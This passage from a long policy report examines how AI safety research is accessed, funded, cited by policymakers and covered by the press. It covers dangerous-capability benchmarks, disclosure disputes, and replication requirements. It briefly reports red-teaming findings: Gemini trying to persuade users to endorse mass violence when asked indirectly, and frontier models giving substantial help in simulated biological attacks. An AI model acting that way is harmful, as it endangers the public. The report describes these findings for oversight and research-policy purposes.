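SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is fairly accessible for a test of dangerous knowledge. The public can read the results in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. SecureBio also gives the 322 questions free to organisations with a record of work on biosecurity or AI safety, subject to export restrictions. Organisations apply by email, and a newcomer to the field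 or a journalist probably would not qualify.

Companies that did not pay into the fund can also get access. Reflection AI, which is not a member of the Forum, includes results on a July 2026 version of the test with 279 questions in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's weights are public, so a researcher with access to the questions could rerun the test without the company's permission. Scores from the two versions of the test may not be directly comparable, which makes it harder to measure progress since o3.

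The bacterial benchmark has become more open since the Forum described it as awaiting a hazard review. Three papers on it appeared in December 2025. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team divided an attack into broad categories, then smaller parts and tasks, and finally questions an attacker might ask. They included practical matters such as avoiding detection, which earlier tests often neglected.

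*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected more than 7,000 possible prompts from web-based work, simulated attacks and existing tests. They kept 1,010 after removing duplicates and prompts that would not show whether a model gave more help than ordinary sources. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team ran the prompts on one frontier model, which the abstract does not name, and had people judge the answers. The team concluded that the benchmark was a workable way to assess risk quickly.

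Outsiders can examine the reasoning behind the bacterial benchmark. But the Forum's September 2026 list included neither the prompts nor the outcome of the hazard review, although the annual report had promised the dataset as well as the papers. Releasing the full dataset to the public would be risky, but an application process like SecureBio's would let other specialists check whether the prompts measure what the team intended.

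In the first of these papers, Ackerman and colleagues point out that a model could fail 75% of the questions and still be dangerous if the 25% it answered correctly gave fairly complete instructions for one task. Another model with the same score might know only scattered facts. Under the Forum's tiers, the public would see the 25% score, but the detailed breakdown needed to tell the two models apart would normally go only to trusted networks.

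### FrontierMath and the late disclosure of OpenAI's role

In November 2024, the nonprofit Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult, original mathematics problems for measuring how well AI systems reason, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch disclosed the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%.

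OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI had this access or that it was the funder. In January 2025 Epoch admitted its mistake, saying that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3 and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

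Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was holding back the solutions to a separate group of 50 to allow independent checks. It said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders therefore had no text to read and no obvious way to check that OpenAI had kept its promise, though the promise may well have been honest.

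The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. OpenAI got its earlier figure using a different version of the model, more computing power and a different set of problems, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. It does show why a nonprofit needs to be able to run its own test instead of repeating a company's score.

Keeping the FrontierMath problems private was justified, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being able to solve new problems. That reason did not apply to the funder's name, and disclosing that OpenAI had paid for a mathematics test posed no security risk.

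### Limits on publication inside the companies

News reports describe similar restrictions inside the companies' own laboratories. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic could be delayed for six months, and researchers had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved release. The main aim was reportedly to stop competitors from benefiting from the research.

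In the same report, one person said that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against a rival. Someone close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said that it often published them after giving the affected company time to respond. Outsiders could not settle the disagreement without seeing the paper.

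In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI, concerned about bad publicity, had become more reluctant to release research on how AI could harm the economy, such as by eliminating jobs. One economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after telling colleagues that the team faced a tension between careful analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI responded that it had expanded its economic research and hired a chief economist to lead it.

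These accounts rely largely on anonymous sources, and both companies still publish a lot. A six-month delay is much less serious than a permanent ban, although in AI it can be long enough for a company to replace the model a paper describes. But any company might withhold research to protect its competitive position or reputation, and neither reason has much to do with preventing attacks. A safety result may therefore be missing for reasons other than security.

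### Telling security from commercial secrecy

Both kinds of reason can apply to the same research. Ackerman and colleagues mention that their earlier experiments found several cases in which frontier models gave a lot of practical help in a simulated biological attack. They explain in a footnote that they can't describe or attribute the experiments because of "non-disclosure and security sensitivity issues". The finding is alarming and relevant to policy, but readers aren't told which models were involved or whether a contract would have kept the experiments secret even if they had been harmless.

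Many company reports on new models also leave out basic facts about methods, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Some change a published benchmark without fully explaining how. The paper proposes a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. The standard asks for the exact version of the model, the number of test runs, a measure of uncertainty and any notable disagreements about what the results mean, hardly any of which would help someone build a weapon.

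McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company remove details that could be dangerous from its public report and show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. That body would then write a statement for the report. The statement could confirm, for example, that the company had described its results accurately and removed only hazardous material, so the public would no longer depend entirely on the company's word.

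This would fit easily into the Forum's tiers, which already allow companies to give sensitive material to government agencies and trusted researchers. The main extra step would be a public statement from someone who had seen the material. Companies might object that a reviewer could leak valuable methods, but they already accept some of that risk when they share material with competitors through the Forum.

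The reviewer would need enough independence to criticise the company. An institute that relied on a company's goodwill for early access to its next model might hesitate to report that a deletion appeared to be commercially motivated. A law or binding contract requiring the company to provide the material would help.

A review of this kind would also miss research that outsiders don't know exists. A public register could record when a company or nonprofit started a safety study, its general subject and who paid for it. If a study on biological misuse had produced no report two years later, a journalist or legislator would at least know to ask why.

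## Whether publications reach policymakers

A safety report can be free to read and still have no effect on government. An organisation that says its research "reached" policymakers can mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence for it | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Available: officials could obtain the work | The full text is free online | Whether any official looked for it |
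| Cited: a policy document refers to it | A footnote or reference list | Research that officials used without naming it |
| Read: an official studied the work | Quotations of specific passages, interviews | Reading that left no trace |
| Changed a decision: officials would otherwise have acted differently | An experiment, or records from before and after | Slow changes in how officials think |

Most studies count policy citations, which are references to research in government, parliamentary or think-tank documents. These are easy to count but hard to interpret, because an official can cite a paper after reading only its summary, or to support a decision already made.

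### Evidence in public comments on AI

A US agency that plans a new rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before it decides. Agencies also ask for comments on broader questions about AI. Each proposal or question has its own file, called a docket. Companies, universities and nonprofits can use comments to send research directly to officials.

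*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence commenters supplied in 40 AI dockets from 10 federal agencies. All of the dockets had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. They contained 13,698 comments. The team removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns and anything shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664 comments.

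An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations, with separate instructions for comments that used links, footnotes and reference lists. In a test on 101 hand-labelled comments, it found between 81% and 90% of the citing sentences, links and references, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct. These errors would distort comparisons between commenters only if the model handled some groups' comments worse than others'.

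The team sorted 26,540 citations by type. Websites made up 54%, research articles 20%, government resources 19% and legal sources 6%. The table compares each kind of commenter with businesses, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All citations (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | About 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
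| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 (no clear difference) |
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the team's statistical model, a comment of typical length has about four citations if it comes from a business and nearly ten if it comes from a university. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with the associations making the legal case.

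Preprints made up 41.9% of 4,451 citations to research articles. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, and some of the others were probably too recent to have done so. Officials who look up the research these comments cite will therefore find a lot of work that no reviewer had checked when the commenter cited it.

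Of 779 commenters, 55.8% also cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of all 3,817 self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. Universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses refer most often to their own research, but this does not match their figures. Of the work businesses cited from their own organisations, 64% was in preprints, compared with 39% for universities.

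### Why the comments show little sign of capture

Some scholars worry about information capture, in which companies gain influence over a regulator by supplying more technical material than others can match or check. If this were happening through public comments, business comments should contain the most evidence, but they contained less than those of every other kind of organisation. Tran and colleagues therefore find little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture AI regulation. They add that companies' limited use of evidence conflicts with their calls for evidence-based policy.

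Companies can also influence officials through lobbying, the press and testimony. A company whose staff regularly meet with an agency has less need to cite many papers in a public comment.

The study also can't show how much of the evidence came from company-funded work, because it classified commenters by type of organisation, not by who funded them. The Partnership on AI would probably count as civil society despite its corporate funding, and the Frontier Model Forum would fit best with the trade associations. Studying the effects of funding would require tracing the money behind each commenter and each piece of research.

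The team also left out second and later attachments, some of which were research papers, so it may have undercounted what well-resourced commenters sent. The "website" category mixes news stories with companies' technical reports, and the count treats a careful summary of a large trial the same as a passing link. The study did not measure whether officials read any of the comments or changed a rule because of them.

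Tran and colleagues report that Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, examined 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this partly to protect their rules in court. An organisation cited in a final rule should therefore check how the agency responded to its comment before claiming influence.

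Comments sometimes affect agencies' decisions. Susan Webb Yackee and other political scientists have found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that businesses influence final rules more than other groups do. In a survey of 115 former staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. If both findings apply to AI, companies' comments have more influence than those of other groups, even though they include less research.

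### Which research policy documents cite

Few academic papers are cited in policy documents. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, searched Overton, a large database of policy documents, for more than 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019. By June 2020, policy documents had cited 3.9% of these publications. The figure was 12.3% for the social sciences and humanities but only 0.93% for mathematics and computer science, where most technical AI research would fall.

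Citations also take years to build up. Policy documents had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 and 0.8% of those from 2019. This delay is a particular problem for AI safety research because models change quickly.

In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) found references to scholarly work in only 7.7% of the 17.5 million documents in a 2025 version of Overton, a database of policy documents. Some of the remaining documents surely drew on research without a reference that the software could detect, so a low citation rate does not prove that officials ignore research. Overton also defines policy documents broadly enough to include think tank reports, so a policy citation may come from someone with no power to make policy.

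These counts are especially likely to miss the influence of industry-funded bodies. Both studies could match a reference to a publication only if it had a DOI, a permanent identifier that journals routinely give their articles. Many reports that organisations publish on their own websites have no DOI, so every relevant official could have read a brief from the Frontier Model Forum without it appearing in such a count.

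*Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024) found that AI policy documents mostly cite articles in high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. That favours researchers who publish in journals over organisations that mainly publish briefs, although an industry-funded body can also pay for journal research. Public comments cite many preprints, but people outside the agencies wrote most of those comments. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) found that citations to preprints had grown since 2015, but it counted them in academic papers about AI and policy, which are not a reliable guide to what officials use.

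### Authors with connections to policymakers

A paper's chance of reaching policymakers also depends on who wrote it. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) examined 230,737 papers cited between 2015 and 2023 by intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Bank and UN bodies. These organisations had directly cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015. The chance of being cited rose above 10% if they had already cited at least eight papers by one of the authors.

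To test whether these authors simply worked on more useful topics, the team matched 2,450 climate modelling papers by the most influential scientists with papers by others on almost identical subjects. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the first group and 28.1% of the second. Many of the influential scientists had also helped write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, so policymakers had good reason to know their names.

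The comparison controlled for subject but not quality, and the influential scientists may have written better papers. Still, a gap of 22 percentage points suggests that personal standing matters. A company-backed fund could therefore increase its policy citations by choosing researchers with good government contacts, even if their work was no better than that of rejected applicants.

Policy influence was less concentrated among a few authors in AI than in climate modelling. In climate modelling, 0.62% of the scientists with policy citations accounted for 30% of the papers cited, while in data science and AI the same share came from 3.5% of such scientists. Newcomers to AI policy may therefore have had a better chance of being noticed, at least up to 2023.

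### Think tanks as suppliers of science

Officials often get scientific findings second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) analysed about 2 million policy documents produced between 1998 and 2021 by more than 200 US think tanks and 100 government organisations. When the government organisations cited a policy document that drew on scientific research, it came from a think tank more often than from any other source. The other policy documents they cited usually came from another part of government. This pattern was especially clear in Congress.

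Like think tanks, the Forum and the Partnership turn technical research and expert discussions into guidance. A legislator's aide with an afternoon to learn about AI and biological weapons is more likely to finish an issue brief than a stack of papers, but depends on whoever wrote the brief to choose the papers fairly. The data end two years before the Forum began, so they show that research can reach government through this kind of guidance, but not how well the Forum gets it there.

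Kim and colleagues found that congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. Think tanks mostly cited others on their own side. Documents that used scientific research were less divided in this way, but the study cannot show that the science caused the difference, since organisations that want to reach both parties may also be more inclined to cite science.

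Democrats and Republicans also use different research. Tran and colleagues cite a finding from *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) that only 5% of the papers cited by partisan committees and think tanks were cited by both sides. The figure is low partly because a paper with only one citation cannot have been cited by both, and in Fang and colleagues' worldwide data, papers with any policy citations averaged only 2.3. But it is still a reason not to treat "Congress" or "policymakers" as a single audience. A report that Democratic staff know well may be almost unknown to the Republicans who take over a committee after an election.

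### An experiment with Brazilian mayors

Testing whether research changes decisions requires comparing officials who received it with similar officials who did not. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments of this kind involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In one experiment, mayors and other local officials could pay to learn the results of studies evaluating public policies. Many were willing to pay, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. They valued large studies more than small ones, but on average they did not care whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

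The other experiment tested whether mayors would act on research findings. Researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes on time. This raised the probability that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points. Because the mayors were chosen at random, differences in wealth or competence are unlikely to explain the increase.

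This is much stronger evidence of influence than a citation count. It suggests that some officials fail to use research because they have never heard of it, which supports spending money on communication. But the researchers took the findings to the mayors in person, so the result is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had only posted them on a website.

Reminder letters were also easy to adopt because they are cheap, bring in money, and don't require a mayor to get a new law passed. A rule that forced AI companies to delay a product would have powerful opponents, and legislators might vote against it even if they understood the research. For AI safety, the Brazilian result probably applies best to modest technical decisions, such as which tests an agency uses.

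### The Partnership on AI report that NIST used

In its review of 2025, Partnership on AI describes its February 2025 report *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya) as "Cited in a NIST report". NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Partnership's report examines how companies record what happens after they release a model, and draws on input from more than 30 organisations and experts.

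*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) fits the review's description of a NIST document, though the review does not name it. The paper was written for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with companies on testing AI models. It lists the problems that make AI systems hard to monitor in real use.

The Partnership's work mattered more to this document than an ordinary citation would suggest. In April 2025, two months after Pratt and Tanjaya's report came out, the center's specialists chose it as one of five starting papers for their literature review. They followed the references in those papers to find others, and the review eventually covered 87 sources. The starting papers in such a search can influence which others the reviewers find.

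Rao and colleagues used the report for three specific points:

- Privacy law and promises to business customers can stop companies sharing records of how people use their models.
- Competition for users and market share can discourage companies from being open.
- Openly released models are especially hard to track, because no single company controls their use.

They also quoted an earlier Partnership report on open models several times, including on the cost of monitoring and uncertainty about what to measure. They thanked three outside reviewers for comments on drafts, including Jacob Pratt, the first author of the 2025 report. The other two came from the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group.

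Government staff almost certainly read the Partnership's work, but it is less clear whether the work changed their conclusions. For each of the three points, the NIST document also gives similar concerns from workshop participants or other papers, so its list of problems would probably have been much the same without the Partnership. The document used the report's account of obstacles but not its recommendations. It is meant to guide future research and sets no rules for companies, so any effect on what companies must do would have to come later.

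### The Frontier Model Forum's testimony to Congress

The Forum had a more direct route to legislators in June 2026, when its director testified before the House cybersecurity subcommittee. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) argued mainly that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks had grown about as fast as past trends suggested, that it posed a real threat to critical infrastructure, and that there were good ways to manage it.

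Meserole cited an early 2025 forecast in which researchers predicted that the best models would score 87% on a software engineering test by early 2026. The leading models at the start of the year scored around 80%, and Anthropic's Mythos later scored 93%. Meserole concluded that the new abilities "should not have come as a surprise", but said that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been "relatively low".

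The Forum had been publishing on frontier AI for nearly three years when Meserole made this admission, and the forecast was also public. If he is right, publishing information had not been enough to get policymakers to notice it. But his testimony includes no survey or other measure of what they knew, and the Forum, which runs a channel between government and industry, has an interest in saying that government needs better ones.

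Meserole said the testimony would not advocate or lobby for "specific policy measures", but urged legislators to strengthen existing ways of sharing information instead of creating entirely new ones, arguing that this would be faster and build on trusted relationships. Whatever its merits, this advice suited the Forum's members, because a new public body with the power to demand information would require more of them than the existing, largely voluntary arrangements do.

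The subcommittee heard from the industry more than once. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Forum member Google, among the witnesses, along with the head of a security company and a policy analyst.

It is harder to establish what Congress took up than it was in the NIST case. The testimony became part of the hearing's public record, and the House Homeland Security Committee named Meserole in its announcement the next day, *ICYMI* (2026). But the headline was about the need for US leadership in developing and deploying frontier models, which was not one of Meserole's three points. The committee may have emphasised a message it already favoured.

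The hearing by itself is evidence that the Forum had legislators' attention that morning, but two of the Forum's requests were specific enough to check later. Meserole asked for guidance on when agencies might disclose companies' information, and on what security information companies may share with each other under antitrust and export control law. If an agency issued either kind of guidance and said it was responding to the hearing, that would be reasonable evidence of influence.

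### Publication compared with direct contact

Direct contact can be much faster than publication. NIST's center held three workshops on monitoring AI in April and May 2025. One had 33 participants from federal agencies, another had 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 participants. Officials could ask follow-up questions and test a draft list of topics, which they then revised in response to comments.

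The workshops also produced information that was scarce in the literature about how people interact with AI systems, while security got more attention in the literature than in the workshops. Rao and colleagues suggest that human-AI interaction may need more research. An agency that relied only on papers or only on meetings might have given one of these subjects too little attention.

The two routes often work together. The Partnership had a published report that officials could quote and an author who could comment on their draft. The report gave Pratt a reason to be involved, and reviewing the draft let Pratt correct any misreading of the report. A university researcher with an equally good paper but no contacts at NIST might have received only a footnote.

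Outsiders can check claims about a publication's influence more easily than claims about influence through meetings and working groups. Anyone can compare the Partnership's report with NIST's document and see which passages officials used. By contrast, Partnership on AI lists "Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice" among its policy work for 2025, but does not identify in its annual review any provision that changed as a result. Many other organisations also tried to influence the code, which is a set of commitments for companies that make general-purpose models.

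NIST's workshops are better documented than most meetings because the center published its questions and many of the answers. But it did not record the sessions or name the speakers. Anonymity probably helped company staff talk frankly about their problems. However, when a participant says monitoring must become cheap enough to be practical, readers cannot tell whether that person works for a company that would have to pay for it.

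## Whether publications reach the public and outside academics

Most people learn about a study from a news story or an online summary and never open the report. An academic who wants to build on the study needs the report, and often the data and model behind it.

Few members of the public are likely to look for a Frontier Model Forum brief on biological safety tests. Visits to its web page would roughly measure direct readership, but they would not distinguish members of the public from people who work in the industry. News coverage is easier to study.

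### Whom news stories about AI quote

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. People in the technology industry made up 67% of those quoted, and academics, officials, civil society groups and everyone else made up the remaining 33%. One article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", while others referred to people from industry simply as AI experts. Some imbalance is to be expected, because stories about companies tend to quote company staff.

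In 2018, nearly 60% of articles about AI in six British outlets already focused on companies' products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. The institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* reports that academics made up about 17% of sources.

*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that a large share of coverage repeated company announcements, and that two specialist technology outlets mostly avoided social issues. Time pressure is one likely cause. Earlier research found that five leading Brazilian technology sites each published about 50 articles a day. Reporters working at that speed need material that is easy to use, and public relations agencies supply it. An industry-funded nonprofit with a press office could get coverage in the same way,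 as could a well-organised critic.

*OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, from the media monitoring company CARMA, describes a more recent study of 12,000 articles from 2025, in which chief executives made up 43% of "top commentator groups". The trade publication Marketing-Interactive gives the same figure, with 26% for academics and 20% for regulators, but describes these as the groups that did most to promote AI's benefits, so the 43% is only a rough sign of how prominent executives are. In later research that included a survey of 6,300 people, CARMA found that chief executives were among the least trusted sources on AI and academics the most trusted, so executives may convince fewer readers than their share of the coverage suggests.

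Coverage that quotes companies heavily can still be critical. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. The study found less hype than critics of the press had claimed, but João Magalhães, one of its two authors, thought the newspapers had still served large technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three US dailies were generally cautious in tone, but more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. Reporters therefore have good reason to call an academic with no ties to the company.

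These studies cover AI news as a whole. Stories about safety research are a small part of it and may rely more on academics.

### Preprints and funders in the news

News coverage of preprints across all subjects fell significantly after the COVID-19 pandemic, apparently because journalists had become more aware of the risks. This caution protects readers from unchecked claims, but in AI it may also keep sound research out of the news until the model it describes is out of date.

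Reporters who want to name a study's funder usually start with the paper, but it may not disclose industry ties. In the social media research that Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined, about three fifths of the articles with industry ties did not disclose them in the text. Even when a paper names its funder, readers may not recognize the industry connection, since few would guess from the name "Frontier Model Forum" that AI companies control it.

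### Summaries from chatbots

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 9% of US adults said they got news from AI chatbots often or sometimes. Only 24% of those who got news this way found it easy to tell what was true. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covers several countries, puts the use of AI for news at 6%, although weekly use of AI for any purpose had risen from 18% to 34% in a year.

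Chatbots also pass on reporters' work. The Decoder's *One in four quotes in AI chatbot responses comes from journalism* describes an analysis of 15 million citations, conducted by Muck Rack, a public relations database. If news stories rely on company sources, chatbot answers based on them probably will too. Another conflict of interest arises when someone asks ChatGPT about a safety study of ChatGPT, because the summary comes from the product under study.

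### Who pays for reporting on AI

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that places reporters in newsrooms, plans to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027. Tani (2026) first reported the plan in October in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, for the news site Semafor, and described the center as close to the AI safety movement.

*Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the first grants as $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a new show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, and $250,000 for a team at the US public broadcaster NPR. Priority subjects include frontier AI companies, lobbying, AI policy and the effects of AI on jobs.

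Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in grants to Tarbell since 2022, 89% of it from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient is also by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, so it could fund both a study and the journalist who reports on it. A newsroom could catch this by comparing its funders with those listed in the study's acknowledgements.

Tarbell says it keeps donors out of its work and stays out of newsrooms' editorial decisions. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. These rules protect individual stories better than the choice of subjects, because a newsroom that wants the money, like a researcher applying for a grant, has a reason to propose a subject on the funder's list.

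A dispute in autumn 2025 tested the disclosure rule. NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI then complained to NBC that a Tarbell fellow had written the story and that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups it mentioned, helped fund Tarbell. The complaint was about the story's funding, not its accuracy. NBC added a disclosure after publication, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). Manifund lists $150,000 from the institute, less than 1% of Tarbell's total, but people who read the story before NBC added the disclosure could not judge whether that funding mattered.

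Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, said the organisation never directs coverage and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Tani found that Tarbell's fellows had produced real scoops, including stories critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by a group with a point of view. A media ethics expert he asked for an opinion declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

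AI companies pay for journalism too. OpenAI has added $10 million to an AI fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news. OpenAI is the only funder of the new round. Half of the money is credit for its products, according to *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). A newsroom that discloses Tarbell's support should disclose OpenAI's too.

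### What a university team needs to repeat a result

An academic can usually get a free paper in seconds, but checking its findings can be much harder. FAR.AI, for example, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. A university team would need five things to repeat the test.

| Requirement | Why it matters | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | Gemini refused the direct request, so the wording affects the result | Some prompts may be too dangerous to publish |
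| The data | The team needs the original conversations and the rules for scoring them | Two teams may disagree about what counts as persuasion |
| The model version | Google reduced the problem after FAR.AI reported it | The company may have withdrawn the old version |
| Computing power | Answers vary, so the team needs many conversations | The cost of running and scoring them |
| Permission | The terms of use may forbid requests for violent material | The company may suspend the team's account |

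The number of conversations matters because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If the conversations are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of conversations)

Suppose the model really complies half the time. With 100 conversations, the team's result could easily be 10 percentage points too high or too low. With 1,000, the margin falls to about 3 points. Running ten times as many conversations costs roughly ten times as much, and someone also has to score them.

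The model version may be the hardest thing to get. Google has since changed Gemini, so a team that tests it today should expect a much lower rate than FAR.AI found. The team would need the old version to tell whether Google's fix worked or the original finding was wrong. Models with public weights avoid this problem because a team can keep its own copy, which nobody else can change.

### Credits and other access schemes

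Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that publishes the weights of some of its models, has offered to help with the computing costs of research on the safety of open-weight models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) invites proposals for up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning (giving an existing model further training).

Suggested topics include safeguards that survive later training, ways to remove dangerous material from training data, and estimates of the worst a determined attacker could do with a released model. Researchers can propose others, and the company says even proof that a lasting safeguard is impossible would be useful.

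Fine-tuning access allows experiments that an ordinary chat account does not, such as trying to train away a model's safeguards and measuring how much effort that takes. But the credits can't pay a student's salary, and they wouldn't help a team repeat the Gemini test, because Google keeps Gemini's weights private.

Other schemes, such as DARPA's AI Forge, Nvidia's pledge of computing time and SecureBio's sharing of its virology questions, also fill only some of the gaps in access. A team accepted into one could still lack something that only another provides.

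### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers who break a company's terms of use can face a lawsuit as well as a suspended account. Barakat recounts that X sued the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate for allegedly violating X's terms while studying antisemitic content on the platform. A court dismissed the case, but a small research group may not be able to afford even a successful defence.

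In 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a "safe harbor" for people who test AI models in good faith. Companies would promise not to take legal action against testers who follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The promise about accounts matters because software that detects misuse can mistake a safety test for an attack.

The main difficulty is that attackers could claim to be researchers. A company could ask testers to apply in advance, but it might then approve the ones it expected to be friendly. A university or independent nonprofit could approve them instead, though newcomers without connections might still struggle to get approved. A voluntary promise is also easier to withdraw than a legal right. Even a legal right to test would not give the Gemini team the old version of the model.

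### The flood of papers on arXiv

A team also has to find the study, which is getting harder. arXiv, the largest preprint server, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same period (Avasthi, 2026). Gault (2026) reports that AI tools have made it easy to write papers of little value, including several papers based on a single study.

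On 1 October arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is about 1,360 a day, and spending ten seconds on each title would take almost four hours.

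The October record does not prove that the limit failed. October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. But one month is too little to judge by, and co-authors can easily get around the limit by taking turns, since it applies only to the person who submits a paper.

People can't read everything, so they probably rely on familiar names, newsletters and recommendations. This helps well-known laboratories and organisations with large mailing lists more than a new university group. The Frontier Model Forum can also publish a brief on its own website at any time. Since 2025, academics have had to get review articles and position papers through peer review before posting them in arXiv's computer science section. Since January 2026, new authors have also needed an endorsement from an existing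 author.

The moderators do need relief. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a small share of authors was submitting large numbers of weak papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks. Avasthi replies that arXiv should aim its remedy at those authors. The current rule allows each researcher two submissions a month, including rejected papers, so a researcher with three finished papers has to hold one back or ask a co-author to submit it.

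Avasthi would prefer automated checks and faster treatment for papers that link their claims to data, code and records of how the work was done. That material is also much of what another team needs to repeat a result. But safety researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold dangerous prompts or data, and a system that rewarded full disclosure could delay their papers. They would need another way to qualify for faster treatment, such as a statement from an independent reviewer who had seen the withheld material.

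## Whether company funding shifts the AI safety research agenda

Company money shifts the research agenda if researchers study different questions with it than they would have studied without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same researcher, so the best available proof is a comparison with similar researchers who did not get the money:

shift = change in topics among funded researchers − change in topics among similar unfunded researchers

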